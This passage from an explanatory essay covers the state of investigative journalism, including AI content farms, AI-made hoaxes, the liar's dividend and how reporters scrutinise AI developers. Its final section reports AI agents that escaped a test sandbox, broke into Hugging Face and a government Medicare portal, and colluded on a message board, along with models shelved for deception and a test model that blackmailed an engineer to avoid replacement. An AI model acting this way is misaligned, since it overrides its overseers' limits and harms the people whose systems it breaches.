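Losing only some reporters might raise a local government's borrowing costs very little. If the increase is proportional to the number of reporters lost, a newsroom that shrinks by a tenth adds about half a basis point, or $5,500 a year on a $100 million bond issue. However, after Craigslist arrived, coverage of local politicians fell by around 30 per cent, although newsroom jobs fell by only 6 per cent. If borrowing costs depend on coverage rather than jobs, a 30 per cent fall in coverage adds about 1.7 basis points, or $16,500 a year. A study like Gao and colleagues' would probably miss an effect of either size, because their estimate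 of 5.5 basis points for a newspaper closure has a margin of uncertainty of about 2.4 in either direction.

A surviving newsroom can also use AI to search budgets and contracts that it no longer has the staff to read. That could preserve part of the watchdog effect if officials believe somebody may be checking, but they are less likely to believe it once reporters stop coming to meetings and asking questions.

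### Who else might be watching

A bigger newspaper exposed the officials in Bell, but only after Rizzo's pay had risen for 17 years. Prosecutors told Matherly and Greenwood that the FBI and other agencies find most corruption cases themselves. National outlets and law enforcement can therefore uncover corruption without a local newspaper, though national outlets often learn of local scandals from local reporters.

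Credit rating agencies and auditors already examine many governments' accounts. Gao and colleagues still found that interest rose after newspaper closures when they compared bonds with the same rating, which suggests that newspapers had provided something the ratings left out. Interest did not rise significantly for insured bonds. The insurer pays if the government defaults, so lenders have less reason to care how officials behave, but the insurance does not improve that behaviour.

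Whistleblowers know things that auditors do not, but they need someone to tell. A Bell resident who suspected that officials were overpaid had no local reporter to contact. Citizens' groups can request records and attend meetings. Khavis recommends that communities without a newspaper set up audits or groups to monitor crime statistics, but his study did not test whether these measures work.

Nonprofit newsrooms are the closest substitute. The Journalist's Resource reports that their number grew from fewer than 25 in 2009 to nearly 400 in May 2023, though the digital ones had only about five employees each on average. Matherly and Greenwood found no significant change in corruption cases after a nonprofit opened. They estimated a fall of 4 per cent, with a margin of about 8 points either way, which is compatible with a useful deterrent effect or with none. Some of the districts they studied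 cover a whole state, where a staff of five could easily make a difference in one city without changing the total. In the 42 counties that gained a newspaper, interest fell by a statistically insignificant one basis point, but the new papers were much smaller than those that had closed.

Internet access did not replace local reporters in these studies. Borrowing costs rose about as much in states where many people were online as in states where fewer were, and Jiang and Kong found that online media did not reduce the effect on pollution. The bond data end in 2015, so they don't cover the newest local news sites.

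Regulators can restrain companies without any press coverage, as long as they keep monitoring them. *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that federal pollution inspections stopped during the 2018–19 US government shutdown, and soot from coal-fired power plants rose nearly 20 per cent above average. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not detectably increase. According to Bohn (2026), the researchers think this is probably because the Environmental Protection Agency had monitored those two pollutants continuously since 1995, and the shutdown did not interrupt the monitoring. Continuous monitoring works well for known pollutants from known sources, but it can't uncover a problem that no regulator has thought to measure.

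## Whether synthetic content buries investigations or makes trusted outlets more valuable

An investigation can restrain officials or companies only if people see it and believe it. Generative AI may make both less likely, because anyone can now produce a plausible article, document or photograph in minutes. But widespread fakes might also lead readers back to the newspapers they trust, and a field experiment in Germany provides some evidence for this.

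### AI content farms

AI content farms are websites that publish large amounts of AI-written text with little or no human editing, usually to earn advertising money or spread propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found 3,006 of them by 17 March 2026, according to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues. Software from the detection company Pangram Labs flags sites where much of the content comes from AI, and human analysts then remove the false positives, as The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* explains.

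NewsGuard (2026) reported that the number of content farms had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. These figures are hard to reconcile, since doubling in a year means about 125 new sites a month on average. Either the farms began to multiply much faster in early 2026, or the new software finds sites that analysts used to miss. NewsGuard published the figures while launching a detection service for platforms and advertisers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

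NewsGuard counts sites, not readers, and a content farm that nobody visits does little harm. If each of the 3,006 sites got 10,000 page views a month, they would have about 7 million a week, a thousandth of the 7.19 billion Chartbeat recorded across its network of publishers in 2025. If each got a million a month, they would have nearly a tenth as many as Chartbeat's publishers. The number of farms is therefore weak evidence that they take many readers from newspapers.

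The farms' effect on advertising may matter more. Many rely on programmatic advertising, which software places automatically on large numbers of sites, and well-known brands often fund the farms without knowing it, according to The Decoder. Some of that money would otherwise have gone to news publishers. An investigation earns very little from such advertisements (half a cent per reader for Mother Jones's prison story), so the farms mainly threaten advertising income from the sport and recipe pages whose profits support investigative teams.

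Some fake sites pose as local newspapers. Index on Censorship cites The Bournemouth Observer, a supposed newspaper in the south of England that the trade site HoldtheFrontPage exposed as AI-written. HoldtheFrontPage's editor, Paul Linford, said the bad writing had made this obvious, but he expects AI text to become harder to spot.

### A freelance writer and a town that does not exist

In August 2025 Jacob Furedi received a pitch from a freelance writer who called herself Margaux Blanchard. Earlier that year Furedi had founded Dispatch, a subscription publication for long reported features. Blanchard offered to visit Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that had supposedly become a secretive training ground for death investigators.

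*Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) describes how Furedi checked the story. He suspected that ChatGPT had written the pitch, and he could find nothing online about Gravemont, a town that does not exist. When he asked how Blanchard had heard of it, she mentioned public records requests and conversations with former trainees. He asked to see the requests, but she ignored the question.

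Furedi alerted Press Gazette, which found that at least six outlets had published Blanchard, including Wired, Business Insider and Index on Censorship, which ran her article on the difficulties journalists face in Guatemala. Her stories quoted people Press Gazette could find no trace of, such as a Chicago woman who supposedly conducted weddings inside video games. Wired had already removed that story after Blanchard insisted on an unusual form of payment. Wired later admitted that the piece "did not go through a proper fact-check process", Press Gazette reports. Business Insider took down her two essays within hours of Press Gazette's questions and later removed pieces by other authors. An editor at City AM, a London business newspaper, traced another fake freelance writer to Nairobi.

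A web search and a request for documents were enough to expose Blanchard. A new publication caught her and Wired did not, so a large staff doesn't guarantee that an outlet will spot a fake. But the founder of Naked Politics, a small British site for young people that had paid her £75 for an article, told Tobitt that limited resources make such checks increasingly hard for smaller outlets. Two hours spent tracing the people quoted in such an article could easily cost more than the writer's fee.

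Furedi thinks writers can fake opinion columns and stories about online life, but not reporting that requires them to visit places and talk to people there. This should protect investigations more than most other journalism. However, investigative reporters also rely on documents from strangers, and AI can now produce fake ones.

### An AI-made whistleblower

In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer at a food-delivery company wrote that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score". Drivers who accepted every badly paid order supposedly stopped seeing well-paid ones. The post got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X got more than 36 million views. Casey Newton, who covers technology companies in his newsletter Platformer, contacted the user and describes what followed in *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

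Newton asked for proof of identity, and the user sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge. The next morning, the user sent an 18-page technical paper with "Confidential" across each page. It fooled Newton at first because its charts and formulas resembled those in real AI papers. But the paper supported every allegation in the Reddit post, even those that had nothing to do with its supposed subject, and the user could not suggest a colleague who might explain it.

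Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which can detect an invisible watermark that Google's tools put in the images they make. Gemini reported that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and later deleted his account. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company also read the paper and pointed out mistakes. The Verge had received a badge too, which wrongly showed "Uber Eats" instead of "Uber", according to Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated*. Both Uber Eats and DoorDash denied the allegations. Jones (2026) writes in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets had given the allegations credibility before the hoax came to light.

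The watermark test worked only because the hoaxer had used a Google tool. Asking for a name and a second source works regardless of the software used, but a real whistleblower who fears being fired might also refuse to give a name. If fakes lead reporters to demand more identification at the outset, reporters will lose some real sources. Investigations such as Connecticut's towing series often begin with a source inside an agency.

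Newton used to find a long technical document credible partly because nobody would spend weeks forging one to trick a reporter, but a forgery now takes minutes. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter about digital deception, told him that time spent on this story was "time you did not spend on real leads".

AI-generated false tips can keep real stories from being reported by taking up reporters' time. For example, a reporter who gets 20 tips a month, five of them genuine, and needs four hours to check each one would find all five in 80 hours. If AI doubled the number of false tips from 15 to 30, checking everything would take 140 hours. If she still had only 80, she could check 20 of the 35 tips and, choosing at random, would find about three of the genuine ones. She would publish nothing false, but about two real stories would go unreported. AI can also help her sort the tips, so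 the loss may be smaller.

### When officials call true evidence fake

Hoaxes also help people who have something to hide. The next engineer who leaks a real document about drivers' pay will face more suspicion because of the Reddit post, and the company could call the document another AI fake. Being able to dismiss true evidence as fake is an advantage known as the liar's dividend. People used this tactic before ChatGPT existed. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of him insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were real.

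Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from calling true reports misinformation, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician called the report misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

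Both versions of the claim worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a false claim of misinformation. The claims even won some support from people in the other party and worked better than an apology. They did not reduce trust in the media in general. A further experiment found that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

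Video was much harder to dismiss. In February 2021, neither version of the denial helped a politician whose words were on video. When Schiff and colleagues repeated the experiment in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, while raising general doubt still had no effect. Between the experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) fell from 22 to 8 per cent, which may have made the denial more believable. But the second experiment took place just after an election, when people may have been more willing to defend their own side.

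A newer experiment found a larger effect for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), 182 people in Germany, most of them students, watched a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

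This conflicts with the American results less than it seems to, because an apology admits the offence and probably lowers the rating by itself. The researchers estimate that only about a sixth of the difference (0.20 of 1.22 points) came from people doubting the video. The experiment had no group that saw the clip without any response, so it can't show whether the deepfake claim left the politician better off than silence would have. It also took place in early 2024, and AI video has become far more realistic since.

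The liar's dividend is therefore well established only for written reports, which politicians can dismiss as "fake news" without mentioning AI. AI adds to the problem if it makes people doubt recordings and leaked documents as well. An investigation that relies on one leaked recording is much more vulnerable to such doubt than one that also has payment records and named witnesses. All these experiments tested politicians, so they are weaker evidence about companies, which have no party supporters to rally.

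### Errors and missing credit in AI answers

Readers who get their news from a chatbot may see a distorted version of even an undisputed finding. The largest test so far is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them. The most common problem was sourcing, where 31 per cent of answers had significant failings, such as giving no source or citing one that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 per cent of answers, some of which also had sourcing problems.

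| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the average substantially. Without it, about 34 per cent of answers had a significant problem and 18 per cent had a significant sourcing problem. In one answer about Elon Musk, Gemini presented jokes from a Radio France comedy programme as fact and linked to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph.

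The test has some weaknesses. The journalists were judging products that compete with their employers, and the questions included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would make. The software tested is also a year and a half old. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 per cent in an earlier round to 37 per cent in this one. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

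Newer tests are smaller and measure different things. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions containing foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). That is bad for publishers because many more people see these summaries than ask a chatbot about the news.

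The same month, however, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims about wars and AI-generated images both before and after it had published articles about those claims. Newsrooms therefore can't rely on chatbots to pass on the facts they establish.

The broadcasters' test checked whether a source supported the answer, not whether the assistant credited the outlet that first reported the story, so an answer about an investigation could cite a rival's rewrite and still pass. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search tools and found all of them bad at citing news. Proper credit would bring few visits, since Pew found that people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only 1 per cent of cases. But an outlet also needs readers to know what it has uncovered, because this persuades people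 to donate and sources to get in touch.

Errors in AI summaries can also damage an outlet's reputation. In a BBC survey, 42 per cent of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained mistakes. A newsroom could spend months checking a story and still lose readers' trust over an error that a chatbot introduced.

### What readers of a German newspaper did after a quiz about fakes

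Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, thought fakes might help a reputable newspaper. If trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable", he said in an interview quoted by beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. He tested the idea with two other economists and a data scientist at Süddeutsche Zeitung, the Munich newspaper that broke the Panama Papers story about offshore companies. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite this experiment when they discuss what their model leaves out.

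Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, explain the result with a simple theory. Fakes make every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can filter some of them out. Suppose a newspaper has an unreliability score of 1 and a social network has a score of 3. Fakes add 2 points to the network's score but only 0.5 to the newspaper's, because the newspaper's checks stop three-quarters of them. The newspaper now scores 1.5 and the network 5. Readers are right to trust the newspaper a little less, but its advantage over the network has grown from 2 points to 3.5.

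In February and March 2025, 17,199 people took a short quiz from the newspaper, and about 94 per cent of them were already subscribers. Half, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to work out which ones AI had made. The other half saw similar pictures and had to name the countries in them. People got 28 per cent of the answers right in the AI quiz, compared with 88 per cent in the geography quiz.

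People who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They also trusted the media slightly less, including Süddeutsche Zeitung, whose average trust score fell by about 0.02 from 2.9 out of 3. But among the roughly 6,000 participants whom Campante and colleagues (2026) could follow on the newspaper's website, those who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5 per cent more visits over the next three days than those who had taken the other quiz. The extra visits seem to have gone to politics and economics rather than sport.

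That increase faded within about three weeks, but the effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, people who had taken the AI quiz were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to still subscribe, and about a third fewer of them had cancelled. The margin of uncertainty is about 0.9 points either way, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice as large. Keeping these subscribers would be worth an estimated €456,000 a year to the newspaper. That is more than twice what the News & Observer spent on its probation series, and the quiz cost almost nothing.

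This experiment is the best evidence that fakes can increase demand for a trusted newspaper, but nearly everyone in it was already a paying subscriber, so it measured whether subscribers stay, not whether new people subscribe. Participants did not say they were willing to pay more. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no remaining difference in worry or trust.

The quiz also came from the newspaper itself, so subscribers may have stayed partly because they appreciated the warning. If so, seeing fakes elsewhere online would help the newspaper less. And a single quiz can't show the effect of years of exposure to fakes. Advanced Television reports that overall trust in news fell to 37 per cent in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, the lowest since 2015, although many things besides AI could explain the fall.

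A larger trial may answer some of these questions. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to divide about 150,000 people on the newspaper's mailing list into three groups. One would get an article and quiz on spotting deepfake videos, one an ordinary article, and one no email. With 50,000 people in each group instead of about 3,000, the margin of uncertainty should shrink to roughly a quarter of what it was. But this trial, too, mainly concerns people who already subscribe, and its public registration contains no results.

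### Whether a small outlet can gain

Süddeutsche Zeitung has hundreds of thousands of subscribers and is famous for its investigations, while local and new outlets have far fewer subscribers and less of a reputation. In the experiment, about three-quarters of the increase in visits came from the quarter of participants who read the site most, averaging more than 11 visits a day. The quarter who read it least, visiting about once every three days, showed no increase. Most people who know of a new investigative site probably read it only occasionally.

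The theory supports the same conclusion. A newspaper gains from fakes only if it can filter out more of them than its rivals can, and filtering takes time and skill. An outlet that lacks either becomes as unreliable as everyone else, and one mistake like Naked Politics' could lose it the trust it hoped to profit from. Furedi's example shows that a small publication can do the checks well, but he also had to persuade readers who had never heard of Dispatch that he does them.

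The financial benefit also depends on an outlet's size. If an outlet with 5,000 members, each paying $15 a month, kept 1.1 per cent more of them, it would have 55 extra members and about $9,900 more a year. That is about a quarter of the cost of the Post and Courier's first "Uncovered" story. Paying an editor $50 an hour to spend four hours a week checking freelance writers and anonymous documents would use up all the extra income. A large newspaper can spread the cost of the same work over many more subscribers.

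Small outlets have some ways around this. They can publish the documents behind a story so that readers can inspect them, and people who meet a local reporter at council meetings are unlikely to mistake the outlet for a content farm. Small outlets can also gain credibility by working with a better-known one, as CT Mirror did with ProPublica. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, reports survey evidence that even AI answers are more believable when they cite a familiar name, which again favours well-known outlets.

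Loyal subscribers can pay for an investigation, but its findings usually have to convince other people too. Connecticut's legislators changed the towing law for everyone in the state, most of whom don't donate to CT Mirror. If fakes make a newspaper's subscribers more loyal but everyone else more doubtful, the newspaper could keep its investigative team and officials could still have less to fear from its reporting.

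## Who scrutinises AI developers

The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. It has also used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check a story about financial regulators, and its reporters write about the political donations of OpenAI's president. Other news organisations receive grants or licence fees from OpenAI and hope that ChatGPT will send them readers. A newspaper that investigates an oil company might lose some advertising, but an AI developer it investigates may be its software supplier, a distributor of its articles, a source of its income and its opponent in court, sometimes all at the same time.

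AI developers are also hard to study from the outside. A reporter can sample the river downstream of a chemical plant, but an unreleased model runs on its developer's computers, and the best evidence of what it did is in logs the developer controls.

### What reporters have exposed

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from saying that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within about a week of her first story, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing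 them from the promise unless it was mutual. The release helped other reporters, because former employees are often the only people who can explain what a developer does in private.

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. He reported in August 2025 that the rules let chatbots hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, announced an investigation the next day.

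In September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had already made its decision, so the story did more to inform the public than to change the company's conduct.

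Reporters have also looked at the industry's political spending. Leading the Future, an American super PAC, campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna promised the group $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). On 30 September The New York Times reported that Brockman was withdrawing his support after an intense backlash. Press coverage was only part of that backlash. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which OpenAI employees pressed the company to explain its links to the group.

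The stories about OpenAI's contracts and Meta's rules clearly meet the definition of investigative reporting, and both companies changed something they had kept from the public. Some of the other stories don't meet that definition, since a scoop about a shelved product may take only days.

### Who told the public about the agent incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that AI agents had broken into part of its systems earlier that week. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that left more than 17,000 events in the company's logs. Hugging Face had told the police but did not know which model was responsible.

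Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that its own models, including one it had not released, had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software around their test environment, used it to reach the internet, and then broke in to look for the test's solutions. Few readers would have guessed from the announcement's title, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, that OpenAI's models were the intruders.

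Hugging Face, the victim, told the public first. OpenAI might have disclosed the breach anyway, since a day before its admission it had reported a separate incident, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). But by then Hugging Face had published its account and called in outside investigators, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping the larger incident secret.

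Reporters then pressed for details, but Brockman dodged their questions at a round table on 23 July, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). The article quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, one of the company's founders, who both wanted OpenAI to publish much more. On 28 July the company added seven points to its post. One was that the models had also used exposed passwords or similar credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time (Fortune, 2026). The pressure may have hurried OpenAI, but its staff were still discovering details themselves, so it is hard to say how much difference the reporters made.

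METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then corrected an important part of the story. OpenAI had written in July that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test. METR investigated with access that OpenAI had agreed to, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

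In another case, the Australian government waited much longer to learn that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for Medicare data. The breach happened in June, but nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". In its July update, OpenAI had said that its review so far had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. That could have been accurate, either because the effects in Australia were small or because OpenAI had not yet found the breach, but outsiders had no way to check.

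OpenAI has since become more open. In September it published a list of "concerning model behavior", which included models concealing information and mistakenly uploading files to the open internet (Leeman (2026), in *Open AI Admits to List of 'Concerning' Behaviors in Tech*). Fortune reported that OpenAI had described 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The public therefore learned about most of these cases months later, from the company responsible for the agents.

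Reporters didn't uncover the Hugging Face attack, and they probably couldn't have, because the evidence was in two companies' server logs. They are better placed to find things that people know about and disapprove of, such as a contract or a set of rules. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, and the case may give reporters more evidence, because lawsuits often make internal documents public.

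### What disclosure rules leave out

A system card is a report that a developer publishes, usually when it releases a model, describing how the model behaved in tests. Some contain facts that no reporter could have found. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a test in which the model was placed in a fictional scenario and often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. But the developer decides what to test and what to publish, and sometimes publishes the card late. Google published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model to the public in March 2025.

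Evaluators such as METR can see much more than a reporter can, but only if the developer gives them access. OpenAI said that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, would publish the terms of their engagement along with their findings. Knowing the terms helps readers judge the work, though a developer can still refuse access next time.

Some disclosure is now compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

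The Californian reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year. Reporters in Connecticut could fight for 4,200 towing forms because state law entitled them to the forms, but they would have no such right to a Californian report about an AI agent.

The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or a catastrophe, but it includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it.

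Comparing the law with the stories shows how little the two overlap:

| Story | Would SB 53 have made it public? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | No, although the law now stops developers from preventing some staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Probably not, because the law concerns catastrophic risks and not conversations with children |
| The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably not, because the reports it requires accompany models that a developer releases |
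| The attack on Hugging Face | Perhaps as an anonymous entry in an annual summary |

SB 53 protects whistleblowers too, but mainly those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers what they tell the authorities or certain people inside the company, but does not protect an employee who gives documents to a reporter, as somebody presumably did with Meta's rules.

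Disclosure laws are still useful to reporters, who can investigate whether a company has followed its published safety framework. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. But under disclosure laws, companies only have to disclose what lawmakers thought to require.

### Money from the companies in the story

OpenAI is one of the more generous supporters of local news. In July 2026 it promised $5 million and another $3 million in credits for its software over two years to the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit newsrooms, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. A similar deal in 2023 paid for direct grants to 31 newsrooms. OpenAI also supports AI fellowships at large regional newspapers through the Lenfest Institute and gives grants and training to members of the publishers' association WAN-IFRA. Since 2025 OpenAI has helped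 pay for Axios to open in new cities, including Pittsburgh and Kansas City. Axios disclosed this at the end of its article and said it has editorial independence.

Tom Rubin, who runs OpenAI's dealings with publishers, told Axios that the partnerships serve the company's mission and show that the technology can benefit society. He may well be sincere, but OpenAI also has an obvious interest in good relations with the press while newspapers are suing it.

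The sums are small for OpenAI but not for the recipients. If the American Journalism Project had divided the first $5 million equally among 31 newsrooms, each would have received about $161,000, enough to employ a reporter on $80,000 for two years, though newsrooms used the support for things like translation, data analysis and fundraising. Most of them cover school boards and county courts, so they will rarely have to choose between OpenAI's money and a story about OpenAI. The conflict is sharper when a company seeks planning permission for a data center in their area.

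Other technology companies have also funded journalism. Google promised $300 million over three years for news projects in 2018, and Facebook promised the same in 2019. In 2022 Facebook, now Meta, stopped paying American publishers for its news section, which left some of them with budget shortfalls. Microsoft shares the cost of the Lenfest fellowships with OpenAI.

Some companies and their owners have bought media outlets. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI acquired TBPN, a talk show popular in Silicon Valley. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* compares this with Jeff Bezos's purchase of The Washington Post and Marc Benioff's of Time. Bezos founded Amazon and Benioff runs Salesforce, both of which sell AI. Owners can influence an outlet more than donors can, because they can choose its editor.

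The stories that embarrassed AI developers give some reason to doubt that this money changes what reporters write. Reuters licensed its news to Meta in October 2024, ten months before it published Meta's chatbot rules. Vox's parent company announced a licensing deal with OpenAI less than two weeks after Piper's first story, and must have been negotiating while she was reporting. The Wall Street Journal's owner, News Corp, has had a deal with OpenAI since the month of the Vox deal.

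But these examples include only stories that editors published. If a deal led another editor to drop a story or not assign one, nobody outside the newsroom would know. Reuters, Vox and the Journal also have other sources of income and could survive losing a licence.

Studies of Google's grants and of advertising suggest where money from AI developers might affect coverage. For *Google, the Media Patron* (2020), Alexander Fanta and Ingo Dachwitz interviewed German journalists and news managers about the grants. They found no evidence that Google had interfered in coverage, though some journalists worried about self-censorship. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), by Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz, found that three personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend a fund if its owner advertised with them, but found no such bias in The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal. *Advertising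 Spending and Media Bias* (2021), by Beattie, Durante and colleagues, found that American newspapers gave less coverage to car recalls by manufacturers that had bought more advertising from them.

If AI money affects coverage as advertising does, small or specialised outlets with few other sources of income are most at risk. The harm would mostly be stories that never appear, which are much harder to notice than false ones. A researcher could look for them by comparing how outlets with and without an OpenAI deal covered the same event, such as the Hugging Face attack. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that outlets with deals were friendlier to technology companies before they signed.

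Depending on a developer's software can also hinder an investigation. A reporter who uploads leaked OpenAI documents to ChatGPT is sharing them with OpenAI. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

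### The dispute over the Tarbell Center

Groups that worry about AI pay for journalism too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, places early-career reporters in newsrooms for several months and pays them to cover AI. Its fellows have worked at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times, among others. In the autumn of 2025, a fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had taken legal action against nonprofit groups that had criticised it.

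*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about what he had written. One of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI and was among the groups in the story. NBC then added a note about the connection. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor, the news site that published Tani's article.

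OpenAI had a point, because readers of the original version could not have known that one of the story's subjects helped to fund the reporter's fellowship. Most newsrooms would expect to disclose this before publication. Another funder, Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tani says it has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Its communications director told Semafor that AI has enormous potential but could pose "some unprecedented risks". People who think those risks are exaggerated say newsrooms are accepting free labour from one side of an argument.

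Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from its fellows' work, and that it never directs coverage. He also accused OpenAI of attacking the reporting without answering it. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Semafor that their own editors supervise the fellows. Tani credits the fellows with newsworthy scoops, including some favourable to AI or critical of Anthropic, but says editors "may want to think twice" before taking reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Semafor had earlier taken a fellow itself, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

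A firewall stops a funder from changing an article, but it can't make the funding neutral. Money for AI reporters will produce more stories about AI, and funders who fear a catastrophe presumably want reporters to take that fear seriously. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's grants, which also pass through an intermediary and come with assurances of independence. But Tarbell pays reporters to cover the industry its funders worry about, so the conflict of interest arises in the reporters' daily work, whereas OpenAI mostly pays for software and training in newsrooms that rarely write about the company.

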